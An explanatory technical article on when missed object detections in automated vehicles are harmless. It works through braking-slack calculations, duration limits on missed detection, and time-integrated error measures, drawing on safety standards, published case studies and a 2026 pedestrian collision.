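# When a momentary missed detection is harmless: later braking, duration limits and time-integrated error measures in automated driving

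## What is a missed detection, and how does it reach the brakes?

An automated vehicle detects the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it with software that processes camera images and lidar scans (distance measurements made with laser pulses) many times a second. A missed detection, or miss, occurs when the software fails to report an object that is present and within range. Many misses are harmless because the next image or scan arrives a fraction of a second later, while the vehicle still has room to brake. Others end in a collision. Anyone arguing that such a vehicle is safe needs to distinguish these cases, and counting misses is a poor way to do so.

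In an example worked through in *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a vehicle is driving itself at 40 km/h towards a car stopped in its lane 34.7 m ahead. The vehicle aims to halt 4 m behind the car, which leaves 30.7 m for braking. Braking at a comfortable 2.01 m/s² would stop it in exactly that distance. Its lidar scans the road ten times a second. Just as braking should begin, the software does not report the car in one scan, but reports it in the next.

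Suppose nothing in the vehicle bridges that gap. It then holds its speed for a tenth of a second and uses up 1.1 m of road on which it should have been braking. The quantity to watch is the required deceleration, the constant braking needed from now on to stop at the intended point:

required deceleration = v² / (2d)

Here v is the current speed and d the remaining distance to that point. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a takes v/a seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2a). Setting this distance equal to d and solving for a gives the expression above. The required deceleration was 2.01 m/s² before the miss and is 2.09 m/s² after it, with 29.6 m left. The vehicle therefore brakes about 4% harder than planned, a difference no passenger would notice.

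### From the sensor to the brakes

Several programs run between the lidar and the brakes, each at its own rate. *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (Sung, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the rates for a typical system built on Autoware, a widely used open-source package for automated driving. Cameras deliver 30 images a second and the lidar delivers 10 scans. A detector, usually a neural network, takes each image or scan and returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and a class such as car or pedestrian. Ten times a second, the detector sends the list to a tracker, which links the boxes over time and can keep tracking an object through a few frames in which the detector missed it. A prediction step estimates where each tracked object will go. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, also ten times a second, and a controller turns the plan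 into steering, throttle and brake commands, which the vehicle executes at 100 per second.

The stream of data shrinks drastically on the way. In that system 100 megabytes of raw sensor data a second become 5 megabytes after perception and 200 kilobytes after tracking and prediction. So the planner never works from the image. The documentation of Autoware describes its main input as a set of perceived objects to avoid or follow. If the stopped car is not in that set, the plan is a plan for an empty lane. (Autoware also supplies a separate obstacle input, so an object that the detector misses may still reach the planner by another route.)

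A wrong plan stays in force until the next one replaces it a tenth of a second later, or about ten executed commands at these rates. In Autoware, each new control command invalidates the earlier ones, so no instruction to keep rolling remains in the software. However, the vehicle is now closer to the stopped car, and faster, than it would otherwise have been. The brakes may also not follow the plan instantly. According to the Autoware documentation (2026), a rate limiter may filter commands to prevent unsafe jumps in acceleration or steering. Such a filter can soften a momentary release of the brakes, but it can also slow the return to braking.

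The controller has to issue a command every 10 milliseconds whether or not perception has finished. If perception is late, as Sung and colleagues point out, the command is based on out-of-date information. This differs from a miss, which gives the controller current but wrong information. For a car standing still in the lane ahead, out-of-date information would often be better.

Ten cycles a second remains common. *Bridging the Gap between ROS 2 and Classical Real-Time Scheduling* (2024), a paper on timing in robot software, measured delays on a simulated Autoware path from the lidar to the collision estimator, with new data arriving ten times a second. Newer designs can run faster. *Beyond Planning* (2026) describes a system that runs 20 cycles a second, with perception taking about 16 of the 50 milliseconds in each cycle. In its experiments, driving collapsed at five perception results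 a second when the vehicle held its last command until the next result, but the driving score hardly changed when a fast control path kept recomputing the command in between.

The duration of a run of missed frames depends on the cycle rate. Five missed frames last half a second at 10 Hz but a quarter of a second at 20 Hz. At 40 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.1 m per frame at 10 Hz and about 0.56 m at 20 Hz.

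### What counts as a miss

Salay and colleagues use "frame" to mean one sensor reading together with the detector's output for it. Judging whether that output is wrong requires the ground truth, which is the list of objects a perfect detector would have returned. Nobody has this list on the road. According to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a complete and objective scene exists only in simulation, and sensors deliver an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of it. For recorded drives, labels that people or other software add afterwards substitute for the ground truth.

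Counting misses also requires a rule for when a reported box matches a real object. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) cites a common one from the KITTI benchmark, a collection of drives recorded in and around Karlsruhe. The rule divides the overlap of the two boxes by the total area or volume they cover, and requires at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian. A box of exactly the right size, placed one metre too far along a four-metre car, scores 0.6 and counts as a miss, although a planner would still brake for it. Any published score includes some misses like this.

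A false positive occurs when the detector reports an object that is not there. The same misplaced box also counts as a false positive, since it matches no real object. A false positive makes the vehicle brake for no reason, while a missed object means it doesn't brake when it should. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) therefore score false positives by the speed the vehicle would lose and missed objects by the peak braking they would demand.

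Only a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle's actions change what it perceives next, can show whether the vehicle can recover from either error. If it fails to brake in one frame, the stopped car is closer in the next and probably easier to detect, but there is less room to stop. An open-loop test runs the detector on a recording, in which the vehicle slows down as it originally did, whatever the detector reports. A miss therefore has no effect on the driving, and later braking can't make up for it.

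### Error, hazardous behaviour, hazard, harm

ISO 21448 distinguishes between these words, which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is still not good enough. Its older companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic parts. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) also uses this division to organise the field. A neural network that fails to recognise a dark car against a low sun has no broken part, so its misses belong under ISO 21448. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO marked it for revision in October 2025.

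The standard's account of cause and effect begins with a functional insufficiency, a weakness in the specification or the performance of some element, and a triggering condition in the scenario that activates it. The result is a faulty output from that element, which the standard terms an "output insufficiency" and which engineers mostly just call an error. Applied to the stopped car, the chain looks like this:

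| Term | In the example | Why the next step may not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The detector's list lacks the stopped car | The tracker bridges the gap, or harder braking makes up for it |
| Hazardous behaviour | The vehicle goes too long without braking | Nothing stands in its path |
| Hazard | A possible rear-end collision | The stopped car drives off, or a human driver brakes in time |
| Harm | People are hurt | |

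ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level, so a detector cannot produce one directly. The standard takes its definition of harm from ISO 26262, which the online glossary *ISO 26262 용어* ("ISO 26262 terms") reproduces as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", so a dented bumper does not count.

Under the standard's definition, a weakness is a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to guard against foreseeable misuse. Until somebody has established that, it is a "potential" functional insufficiency. A detector that occasionally drops single frames may therefore have a visible flaw but no confirmed insufficiency. Confirming one requires a limit on how much the detector can miss, and the standard provides a framework for this but no number. In its own example of a triggering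 condition, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes "at X g for Y seconds", and the developer has to fill in X and Y. One way to set the limit for misses is to use a hazardous error pattern, which specifies the timing and size of the errors that can make the vehicle behave dangerously in a given scenario.

### Why a detection rate cannot answer the safety question

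Detectors are usually scored by the share of objects they find in each frame. Salay and colleagues (2021) tested PointPillars, a lidar detector, on KITTI frames with a car ahead. It missed that car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. *TRIM* (2026), a study of how to monitor lidar detectors while they run, describes them as still prone to missing pedestrians and other vulnerable road users when sensor returns are sparse, the weather is bad or something blocks the view.

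Two detectors with the same miss rate can lead to different outcomes. In this example, each misses 10% of the roughly 50 frames in the approach to the stopped car. Detector A misses five scattered frames, one in every second of driving, while detector B misses five in a row, starting 19.65 m from the car. The calculation assumes that there is no tracker and that the brakes respond at once. It also uses the case study's limits, so the vehicle accelerates at 3.02 m/s² whenever the car is absent from the list and brakes at no more than 2.86 m/s². With detector A, the vehicle overshoots its intended stopping point but stops about 2.3 m behind the car. With detector B, it hits the car at a little over 1 m/s.

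Salay and colleagues found by calculation and simulation that 19.65 m is the worst place for an interruption of braking to start in their scenario. An interruption of 0.48 seconds there is enough to cause a crash. Their actual vehicle would have avoided a crash with either detector, because its tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later reused that figure. Even with a tracker, though, the detection rate is not a reliable measure of safety. In a test of twenty approaches of 50 frames each, a detector with a 10% miss rate misses the car in 100 of the 1,000 frames. It could detect the car in every frame of eighteen approaches and in no frame of the other two, where the tracker would never receive an object to track.

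Piazzoni and colleagues write the vehicle's response as R = DP(W + E), where W is the true surroundings, E is the perception error and DP is the driving policy, the rules by which the vehicle chooses its actions. A detection rate summarises E, but safety depends on R. When they fed artificial misses into the Apollo driving software in a simulator, the length of the longest gap affected the collision rate much more than the share of frames detected. Safety arguments have often not explained how detection performance affects safety. Salay and colleagues describe an earlier template in which one sample claim limits crashes to 89 per million miles and another has a detector identify traffic lights in 87% of images, but the template doesn't show how the detection rate relates to the crash rate.

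Besides leaving out timing, the detection rate gives a parked car behind a fence the same weight as a stopped car in the lane. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) argues that the standard tracking scores also ignore an object's relevance to the driving task, so they cannot identify the events that lead to vehicle failures. The share of errors that matter may be small. On two public datasets of recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. This result depends on where they set the thresholds, and they do not offer it as a substitute for closed-loop testing.

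Ordinary counts of hits and misses are still useful. The same checklist cites work in which they predicted driving performance better than scores built around the planner. A detector that misses less will usually be safer, but its score cannot show whether a particular vehicle, with a particular run of misses, will stop in time. Judging that requires knowing when later action can still make up for a miss, and what a test should measure instead of the share of frames detected.

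## When can later braking make up for a miss?

Later braking can make up for a miss as long as the vehicle can brake harder than it currently needs to. Its slack is the difference between the braking it can deliver and the braking it needs. A miss raises the braking it needs, so the slack shrinks. Once the slack is gone, braking alone can no longer prevent a collision.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) works through a case simple enough to check by hand. A vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), its top speed in the scenario, and a stationary car stands 117.5 m ahead. The vehicle should stop 5 m behind the car, which leaves 112.5 m for braking. Its normal braking, at 1 m/s², takes exactly that distance. It can brake at 8 m/s² in an emergency, so it starts with 7 m/s² of slack. Whenever the software reports nothing ahead, the vehicle stops braking and accelerates at 1 m/s²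 until it is back at top speed.

The basic calculation simplifies by assuming that the vehicle measures speed and distance perfectly and that the brakes respond instantly. It also assumes that no tracker estimates the object's position during missed frames, so every missed frame is also a braking interruption (a period in which the vehicle should brake but does not).

### The policy that does the compensating

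At every step, the vehicle recalculates the required deceleration, v²/(2d), from its current speed and remaining distance. It then follows three rules:

- If the required deceleration is below 1 m/s², it does not brake, and it may accelerate up to its top speed.
- If the required deceleration is between 1 and 8 m/s², it brakes at exactly that rate.
- If the required deceleration is above 8 m/s², or the vehicle is still moving when it passes the intended stopping point, it brakes at 8 m/s².

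If no detection is missed, recalculating the required deceleration gives the same value. After one second of braking at 1 m/s², the vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s and has covered 14.5 m, which leaves 98 m. The required deceleration is 14²/(2 × 98), which is again 1 m/s². If a miss interrupts braking, the result is higher, and the vehicle brakes at the new rate until it stops. The calculation uses only the current speed and distance, so it corrects for the miss without needing a record of it.

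If the vehicle missed the car at the start and then still braked at the originally planned 1 m/s², it would stop 1.5 m further on for every 0.1 s of delay, so a third of a second would use up the whole 5 m gap. If it recalculates its braking instead, it can go without braking for almost seven seconds, as the derivation below shows.

The policy also corrects errors other than misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider a vehicle that always brakes at 86% of the rate it has calculated. Because it slows down too little, the calculated rate keeps rising, so the vehicle brakes harder and harder as it approaches the intended point, which it overshoots by less than 2.5 cm. Even at 50%, it overshoots by less than 2 m, which leaves more than half of the gap.

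The abrupt switches between the three rules would make the ride jerky, and a real controller would smooth them. Its braking would still have to average close to the required deceleration for the vehicle to stop where it should.

### One missed frame

Suppose that the detector misses the car in a single frame at the start of the approach, just as braking should begin. The vehicle is already at top speed, so it holds 15 m/s for 0.1 s and covers 1.5 m. That leaves 111 m to the intended stopping point, and the required deceleration becomes

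15² / (2 × 111) = 225 / 222 ≈ 1.014 m/s²

It was 1.00 m/s² before. The vehicle brakes 1.4% harder and stops in the same place, 5 m behind the car.

A frame missed later in the approach costs more. During an interruption the required deceleration rises, per second, by

(v / d) × (required deceleration + acceleration during the miss)

and v/d grows as the vehicle nears its stopping point. By the time it has slowed to 2.5 m/s, it has 3.125 m left. One missed frame there lets it speed up to 2.6 m/s and cover 25.5 cm, and the required deceleration goes from 1.00 to 1.18 m/s². That is about thirteen times the increase at the start, but the brakes can still deliver almost seven times as much.

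In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020), of Intel, asked whether a sensor that correctly identifies an object in 59 out of 60 frames has failed. Weast answered that a sensing failure matters only if it could lead to a safety incident, for example because the vehicle does not respond to a dangerous situation as its safety rules require. By that standard, the missed frame above is not a failure. This seems right for this approach to this car, but it goes too far as a judgement of the detector, because the same detector will also be running when the vehicle has no time to spare.

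### The shortest interruption that leads to contact

Czarnecki and Kuwajima report that an interruption must last at least 1.97 s to make this vehicle touch the car. They omit the algebra, which takes only a few lines. Let v and w be the vehicle's speeds at the start and end of the interruption.

1. Up to the interruption, the vehicle has braked normally at 1 m/s². It is therefore v²/2 from its intended stopping point and v²/2 + 5 from the car.
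2. During the interruption it accelerates at 1 m/s² from v to w, and covers (w² − v²)/2.
3. Afterwards it brakes at 8 m/s², and needs w²/16 to stop.
4. It just touches the car if the distances in steps 2 and 3 add up to the distance in step 1:

(w² − v²)/2 + w²/16 = v²/2 + 5

Moving the v² terms to the right gives (9/16)w² = v² + 5, so

w = (4/3)·√(v² + 5)

At 1 m/s², going from v to w takes w − v seconds. An interruption that begins at speed v therefore leads to contact if it lasts

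T = (4/3)·√(v² + 5) − v

T is smallest where its derivative with respect to v is zero. This gives (4/3)·v = √(v² + 5), so 16v² = 9v² + 45 and v² = 45/7. The worst moment for an interruption to begin is therefore when the vehicle has slowed to about 2.54 m/s, 8.2 m from the car. Substituting that speed into the formula gives T = √35/3, or 1.97 s, which matches the published value.

The formula holds for starting speeds up to about 11 m/s. Above that, the vehicle gets back to its top speed before the interruption ends and then stops accelerating. An interruption from the start is the easiest case, since the vehicle holds 15 m/s. An emergency stop from that speed takes 15²/16 = 14.06 m, so the vehicle can travel for 6.90 s, covering 117.5 − 14.06 = 103.44 m, before it has to brake.

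| Speed when the interruption begins | Distance to the car | Duration that leads to contact |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 117.5 m | 6.90 s |
| 12 m/s | 77.0 m | 4.50 s |
| 10 m/s | 55.0 m | 3.66 s |
| 5 m/s | 17.5 m | 2.30 s |
| 2.54 m/s | 8.2 m | 1.97 s |
| 1 m/s | 5.5 m | 2.27 s |

The worst moment for a miss comes near the end of the approach, when the vehicle is hardly moving, because little road is left and even a slow vehicle uses it up in a couple of seconds if it is accelerating. Earlier in the approach, the vehicle covers a lot of road per second but still has a lot left. In the last metre or so, the vehicle is so slow that the 5 m gap lasts longer again.

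The result does not depend on the approach speed. A vehicle that had slowed from 30 m/s at the same gentle rate would pass through the same 2.54 m/s and have the same minimum of 1.97 s. The gap matters a great deal. With the other values unchanged, the minimum is √(7g/9) seconds for an intended gap of g metres, so halving the gap to 2.5 m reduces it to 1.39 s.

The boundary is also sharp. If the detector misses the car in 19 consecutive frames from the worst point, at ten frames a second, the vehicle stops about 36 cm short of it. With 20 frames it hits the car at 1.5 m/s. (Longer interruptions can cause faster impacts, which is where injury severity comes in, and several short interruptions are no worse in this model than a single one of the same total length.)

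For the vehicle of Salay and colleagues, the same algebra reproduces their minimum of 0.48 s. It puts the worst starting point about 15 m from the stopped car instead of 19.65 m, but the limits at those two distances differ by less than 0.01 s. Their limit is about a quarter of the 1.97 s limit, mainly because their vehicle starts with only 0.85 m/s² of spare braking instead of 7 m/s², and because it accelerates three times as fast when the stopped car disappears from the detector's list.

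A miss is not necessarily harmless just because the vehicle avoids hitting the car in front. After a five-second interruption at the start of the scenario, the vehicle has to brake at 3 m/s², and after six seconds at 5 m/s². Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended hard braking as a hazardous behaviour in itself, since another vehicle may hit the braking vehicle from behind. Making up for a long miss can therefore shift the risk to the following vehicle, and the 6.90 s figure does not include that risk.

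### When there is no slack

Now put the same vehicle 14.06 m from the stopped car at 15 m/s. It can avoid contact only by braking at 8 m/s² immediately. If the detector misses the car in one frame, the vehicle covers another 1.5 m before it brakes, and 12.56 m remain. The speed u at which it hits the car follows from

u² = 15² − 2 × 8 × 12.56 = 24

so u is about 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h. At the start of the approach, the same missed frame raised the required braking by 0.014 m/s².

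The 24 in that calculation is 2 × 8 × 1.5, twice the braking rate times the distance lost. The impact speed therefore grows with the square root of the delay, so very short delays raise it disproportionately. A delay of a hundredth of a second would cause an impact at 1.5 m/s.

*Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review, describes the brake threat number, the deceleration a vehicle needs to avoid a collision divided by the maximum it can achieve. In the stopped-car scenario, it starts at about 0.12. At 1 or more, braking cannot prevent the collision, provided the other road user moves as the calculation assumes. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of alarms for automated navigation, treats the last time step before the number crosses 1 as a deadline and counts an alarm as useful only if it comes at least 0.1 s before that. If the number is above 1 from the first time step, no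 alarm could have helped.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) lists late detection among the reasons why automatic brakes come on too late. It concludes that once the deadline has passed, the crash is "physically bound to happen", except where the other vehicle brakes hard or decisive steering avoids it. The stopped-car calculation includes neither exception, so a vehicle with a free lane beside it may have a little longer than the formula gives.

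### Slower reactions and slippery roads

The 1.97 s limit applies only if the vehicle brakes at full strength the instant the car reappears, which real vehicles don't do. To allow for this, Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend starting the scenario before braking is due, lengthening each interruption by the reaction delay, and including the software's predictions of speed and distance in the model. If the vehicle keeps accelerating during the delay, the time that the detector can safely miss the car shrinks by the full delay. A delay of 0.5 s reduces it from 1.97 s to 1.47 s.

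Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a well-known set of safety rules, also makes the seemingly pessimistic assumption that the vehicle keeps accelerating. RSS defines the distance that a vehicle has to keep from the one in front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that this distance allows for a response time, the longest that the rear vehicle may take to begin the required braking. The rules don't limit what the vehicle does in that time, so the worst case is acceleration at the maximum rate. A vehicle that keeps its RSS distance can therefore tolerate a miss if the miss and the ordinary delay together fit within the response time. Kaul and colleagues also include reaction time in their score for missed objects.

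A miss can also restart the delay between detection and braking. In the highway runs of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 s. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision, although the software had detected the vehicle again by then. The shortest time to collision fell from 1.9 s to 0.7 s. Gaps much shorter than 1.97 s could still cause crashes, presumably because emergency braking was already due and there was little time to spare. In stop-and-go traffic the vehicles collided less often, but they came within a metre of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% with normal perception.

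A slippery road also reduces slack by limiting how hard the vehicle can brake. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis using Traffic Microscopic Simulation* (2018) calculates the maximum available deceleration from the slope of the road and the friction between tyres and surface, which depends on speed, vehicle type and pavement condition. A 5% descent alone reduces the available deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². If friction limits braking in the stopped-car scenario to 3 m/s², the shortest interruption that leads to contact falls from 1.97 s to 1.58 s.

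The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change to the scenario | Shortest interruption that leads to contact | If it begins at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 s | 6.90 s |
| The vehicle holds its speed during the miss and does not accelerate | 2.96 s | 6.90 s |
| The intended gap is 2.5 m | 1.39 s | 6.73 s |
| Braking resumes 0.5 s after the car reappears | 1.47 s | 6.40 s |
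| The brakes deliver at most 3 m/s² | 1.58 s | 5.33 s |

Changes can add up. With both the slippery road and the half-second delay, about 1.08 s remains, little more than half the original limit.

Friction makes it hard to set a single limit for a detector. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give it as an example of a condition that affects whether a failure to brake leads to harm but does not affect the camera's input. Snow would change the image, but a thin film of ice might not. On such ice, the detector could perform as well as on a dry road but have less time to correct its misses.

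### When the object appears too late

All of these figures assume that the vehicle could have seen the obstacle well before it had to brake. A pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars may appear when the required deceleration is already above the maximum.

This seems to have happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near a school. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the taxi was travelling at 17 mph on a dry road. The girl crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles, and the taxi braked but hit her, causing what she reported as minor injuries. Waymo adds in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the software detected her as soon as she began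 to emerge, and that the taxi slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

By Waymo's account there was no miss, but one that delayed braking by a tenth of a second would have raised the impact speed from 6 mph to an estimated 10 mph. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the vehicle would have travelled another 0.76 m before it began braking, assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s². Later braking could not have made up the difference, since the vehicle was already braking hard.

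In such a place, a vehicle can make up for a miss only if it was already driving more slowly. If it can brake from 17 mph to 6 mph in a given distance, it can stop in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or just under 16 mph. This estimate is rough, because the girl was moving and a slower vehicle would have met her at a different point. The crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit, and there were reasons for caution before she came into view. When NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation, it noted that the crash happened during school drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

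Under the RSS rule for this situation, as Weast describes it, the vehicle should be cautious where its view is limited and make a reasonable assumption about how fast a hidden pedestrian might be moving. Choosing that assumption is difficult because one that covers every child who might run out would require vehicles to drive very slowly past every row of parked cars.

Evaluations also need to exclude collisions that no braking could have prevented. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026), which tested braking on 155 simulated routes, excludes side and rear impacts, as well as any collision where the need to brake arose less than v/(6 m/s²) + 0.4 s before contact. At 15 m/s that is 2.9 s. By this definition, braking could not have prevented most of the collisions on its routes. However, the rule is lenient for a stationary obstacle. At 15 m/s, an unbraked vehicle covers 43.5 m in 2.9 s, while one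 that reacts in 0.4 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs less than 25 m to stop, so some of the excluded collisions may have been avoidable.

### Decisions that braking cannot undo

Braking is the right response in all the cases so far, but not after some decisions. Salay and colleagues give the example of a vehicle waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. For several frames, its detector misses an approaching car or misjudges the car's position or speed, and the vehicle begins to turn. If the oncoming driver cannot stop, the two collide. The faster the oncoming car, the fewer missed frames it may take to cause a collision.

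Even in this turn, the vehicle can correct a miss in the first moments. Suppose it waits 2 m short of the oncoming lane and pulls away at 2 m/s², with brakes that deliver 8 m/s². For about 1.3 s, it can still stop before entering the lane. A miss only in the frame when it decides to go is therefore harmless if the software checks again in the next frame and can abandon the turn. If the software commits to the turn without checking again, a miss in that one frame is enough to cause a collision.

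After 1.3 s, stopping would leave the turning vehicle in the path of the oncoming car, so the vehicle may have nearly all of its braking capacity left but be unable to use it. Whether they collide then depends on how quickly the turning vehicle can clear the lane, and on whether the oncoming driver has seen it and has room to brake.

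## Does the total time missed measure the danger?

The easiest way to summarise a series of misses is by total missed time, the summed duration of all misses of one object during one approach. At ten frames a second, ten scattered missed frames count as one second, and so does a single gap of ten frames. However, two approaches with the same total can end very differently because real vehicles adjust their braking. If they never did, there would be a good physical reason to use a sum of this kind.

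### If the vehicle sticks to a fixed plan

The vehicle approaching a stopped car at 15 m/s should brake at 1 m/s² for 15 seconds and halt 5 m behind it. Suppose that after a miss it goes back to braking at 1 m/s² without recalculating its plan. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that it holds its speed during a miss.

Let e(t) be the braking shortfall at time t, the planned deceleration minus the actual one. Here it is 1 m/s² during a miss and zero otherwise. By time T the vehicle is faster than planned by the sum of all the braking it has left out:

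excess speed = ∫₀ᵀ e(t) dt

In this case, the vehicle's excess speed is the total missed time multiplied by 1 m/s². Two missed seconds leave the vehicle travelling 2 m/s too fast, whenever they occur.

The vehicle also loses distance, because it travels too fast from the miss onwards. A shortfall at time t adds to the speed at every later moment, so it counts for the T − t seconds still to run:

lost distance = ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) · e(t) dt

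If the two missed seconds come at the very start, the vehicle would travel 28 m farther than planned by the end of the 15 seconds, compared with 4 m if they come 12 seconds in. In both cases it would still be moving at 2 m/s and need another 2 m to stop, for a total of 30 m or 6 m more road than planned. The plan leaves a gap of 5 m, so the vehicle hits the car in both cases, at 7.1 m/s after the early miss and 1.4 m/s after the late one.

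So the plain sum of missed time gives the excess speed but not the lost distance, which determines whether there is a collision. With a fixed plan, an early miss loses more distance than a later one of the same length.

### If the vehicle recalculates its braking

Recalculation reverses this order. During an interruption, the required deceleration rises each second by v/d times the sum of the required deceleration and the vehicle's acceleration. A vehicle that brakes evenly to a stop needs another 2d/v seconds to do it, so v/d is 2 divided by the braking time left, and the rule becomes:

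rise per second = 2 × (required deceleration + acceleration) / braking time left

If the vehicle follows a fixed braking plan, the effect of a miss is multiplied by the time remaining, but if it recalculates the plan, the increase in required braking is divided by that time. After an early miss, the vehicle can spread the correction over many seconds and brake only slightly harder throughout. A late miss requires a larger increase because hardly any time is left.

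This rule applies to stopping at the intended point. A collision occurs only if the vehicle also crosses the 5 m gap, so the worst moment comes shortly before the end of the approach.

The table shows the effect of a two-second interruption at different moments. The vehicle again accelerates during a miss, as in the original scenario. The middle column gives the extra distance it would need if it kept braking at 1 m/s² afterwards, and more than 5 m means a collision.

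| Speed when the two seconds begin | Extra road needed with fixed braking | Result with recalculated braking |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (at the start) | 30 m | Brakes at 1.36 m/s², stops 5 m behind the car |
| 10 m/s (after 5 s) | 44 m | Brakes at 2.57 m/s², stops 5 m behind the car |
| 5 m/s (after 10 s) | 24 m | Brakes at 8 m/s², stops 2.4 m behind the car |
| 2.57 m/s (after 12.4 s) | 14 m | Hits the car at 1.5 m/s |
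| 1 m/s (after 14 s) | 8 m | Brakes at 8 m/s², stops 0.9 m behind the car |

(The first row has a smaller middle figure than the second only because a vehicle at top speed cannot accelerate any further.)

The total missed time is two seconds in every row. At the start, a passenger might notice slightly firmer braking than usual. At 2.57 m/s, the same two seconds of missed detection lead to a collision.

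### Several interruptions or one

Real detectors rarely produce just one gap. An approach of 150 frames allows 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of hits and misses, far too many to simulate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid this problem with a theorem, stated without proof, that for any series of braking interruptions there is a single interruption of the same total duration that leads to a higher impact speed. To find the worst outcome for a given total, they therefore only need to consider single interruptions and vary when they begin.

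Their example has two interruptions, of 1.9 and 2.1 s. After the first, which begins about 2.6 s into the approach, the vehicle has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². After the second, which begins at about 6.6 s, the vehicle brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s² but still hits the car at 6 m/s. Neither interruption alone would have caused a collision. Without the first, the second would have left the vehicle needing to brake at about 3.6 m/s², less than half its maximum.

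In the model, a single interruption of 2.39 s produces the same impact speed as 4 s of less well-timed interruption. It has to begin when the vehicle has slowed to 3.6 m/s and is 11.5 m from the car, and the vehicle then accelerates until it hits the car.

If the same 4 s of missed detection are continuous, they can do far more damage or none, depending on when they begin. If the detector misses the car for the first 4 s of the approach, the vehicle brakes at 2.14 m/s² and stops where it should. If the 4 s begin when the vehicle has slowed to 8.7 m/s, it hits the car at 12.7 m/s, more than twice the impact speed in the published example.

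Informally, the theorem holds because a vehicle brakes harder between two interruptions than it did before the first. In the example, it brakes at 2 m/s² for about two seconds between them. Merging the interruptions removes this period of harder braking, so the vehicle enters the merged interruption having braked only at the gentle original rate.

Even a very brief detection partway through a gap can matter. Suppose the detector misses the car for one second, starting near the worst point, then detects it for a single frame and misses it for another second. During that frame, which lasts a tenth of a second, the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and slows by 0.8 m/s. The total missed time is the same as in an unbroken two-second gap, but the vehicle stops about three-quarters of a metre short of the car instead of hitting it at 1.5 m/s.

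### A safe limit, but a poor ranking

The theorem justifies a limit on total missed time. If the shortest single interruption that leads to contact lasts 1.97 s, no combination of interruptions with a smaller total can lead to contact. An evaluator can check this limit without knowing when the interruptions occurred or how long each lasted.

The limit is cautious because it always assumes the worst timing. Suppose the detector misses every fifth frame throughout the approach. The vehicle then alternates between braking for 0.4 s and accelerating for 0.1 s, braking slightly harder each time. Its required deceleration rises from 1 m/s² to about 2 m/s² by the sixteenth miss and to 6.6 m/s² after the last, and it stops exactly where it should, 5 m behind the car. By then the detector has missed 22 frames, or 2.2 s in total. This exceeds both the limit and the 2.0 s that causes a collision when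 the missed frames are consecutive and occur near the worst point.

The total therefore does not rank individual sequences by danger. A harmless sequence can have a much higher total than one that leads to a collision. For example, a six-second gap at the very start also ends without contact. Raising the limit would not fix this, because above 1.97 s at least one permitted sequence leads to a collision. This is why Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe limits of this form as the tightest that the form allows. A less cautious limit would have to use more information than the total, such as the timing of the misses.

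Salay and colleagues accept the same drawback in their safety case. They assume that every approach with at least the critical number of misses ends in a crash, although they point out that scattered misses above that number may do no harm. This assumption is sensible for showing that a vehicle is safe, but it is a bad basis for choosing between two detectors, because the one with the higher total may have misses that matter less.

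Simulations have produced similar results. In some of the tests run by Piazzoni and colleagues, the success rate rose as the other vehicle was detected in more frames, but stayed flat above a detection frequency of about 75%. Even at a low detection frequency, the simulated vehicle could avoid a collision if each gap in detection was short enough.

### Drivers who look away from the road

Researchers have studied the same question in human drivers for longer. A driver who looks at a phone misses the car ahead for as long as the glance lasts, and recordings of ordinary driving show both the glances and what happened next.

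The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examined rear-end crashes and near crashes. Most of the crashes involved glances shorter than two seconds. Typically the driver looked away just before the gap to the vehicle ahead began to close, and did not look back until it was too late. Even a short glance could lead to a crash if the situation changed quickly during it. The worst moment to miss a stopped car depends only on geometry, but in moving traffic it also depends on when the vehicle ahead brakes.

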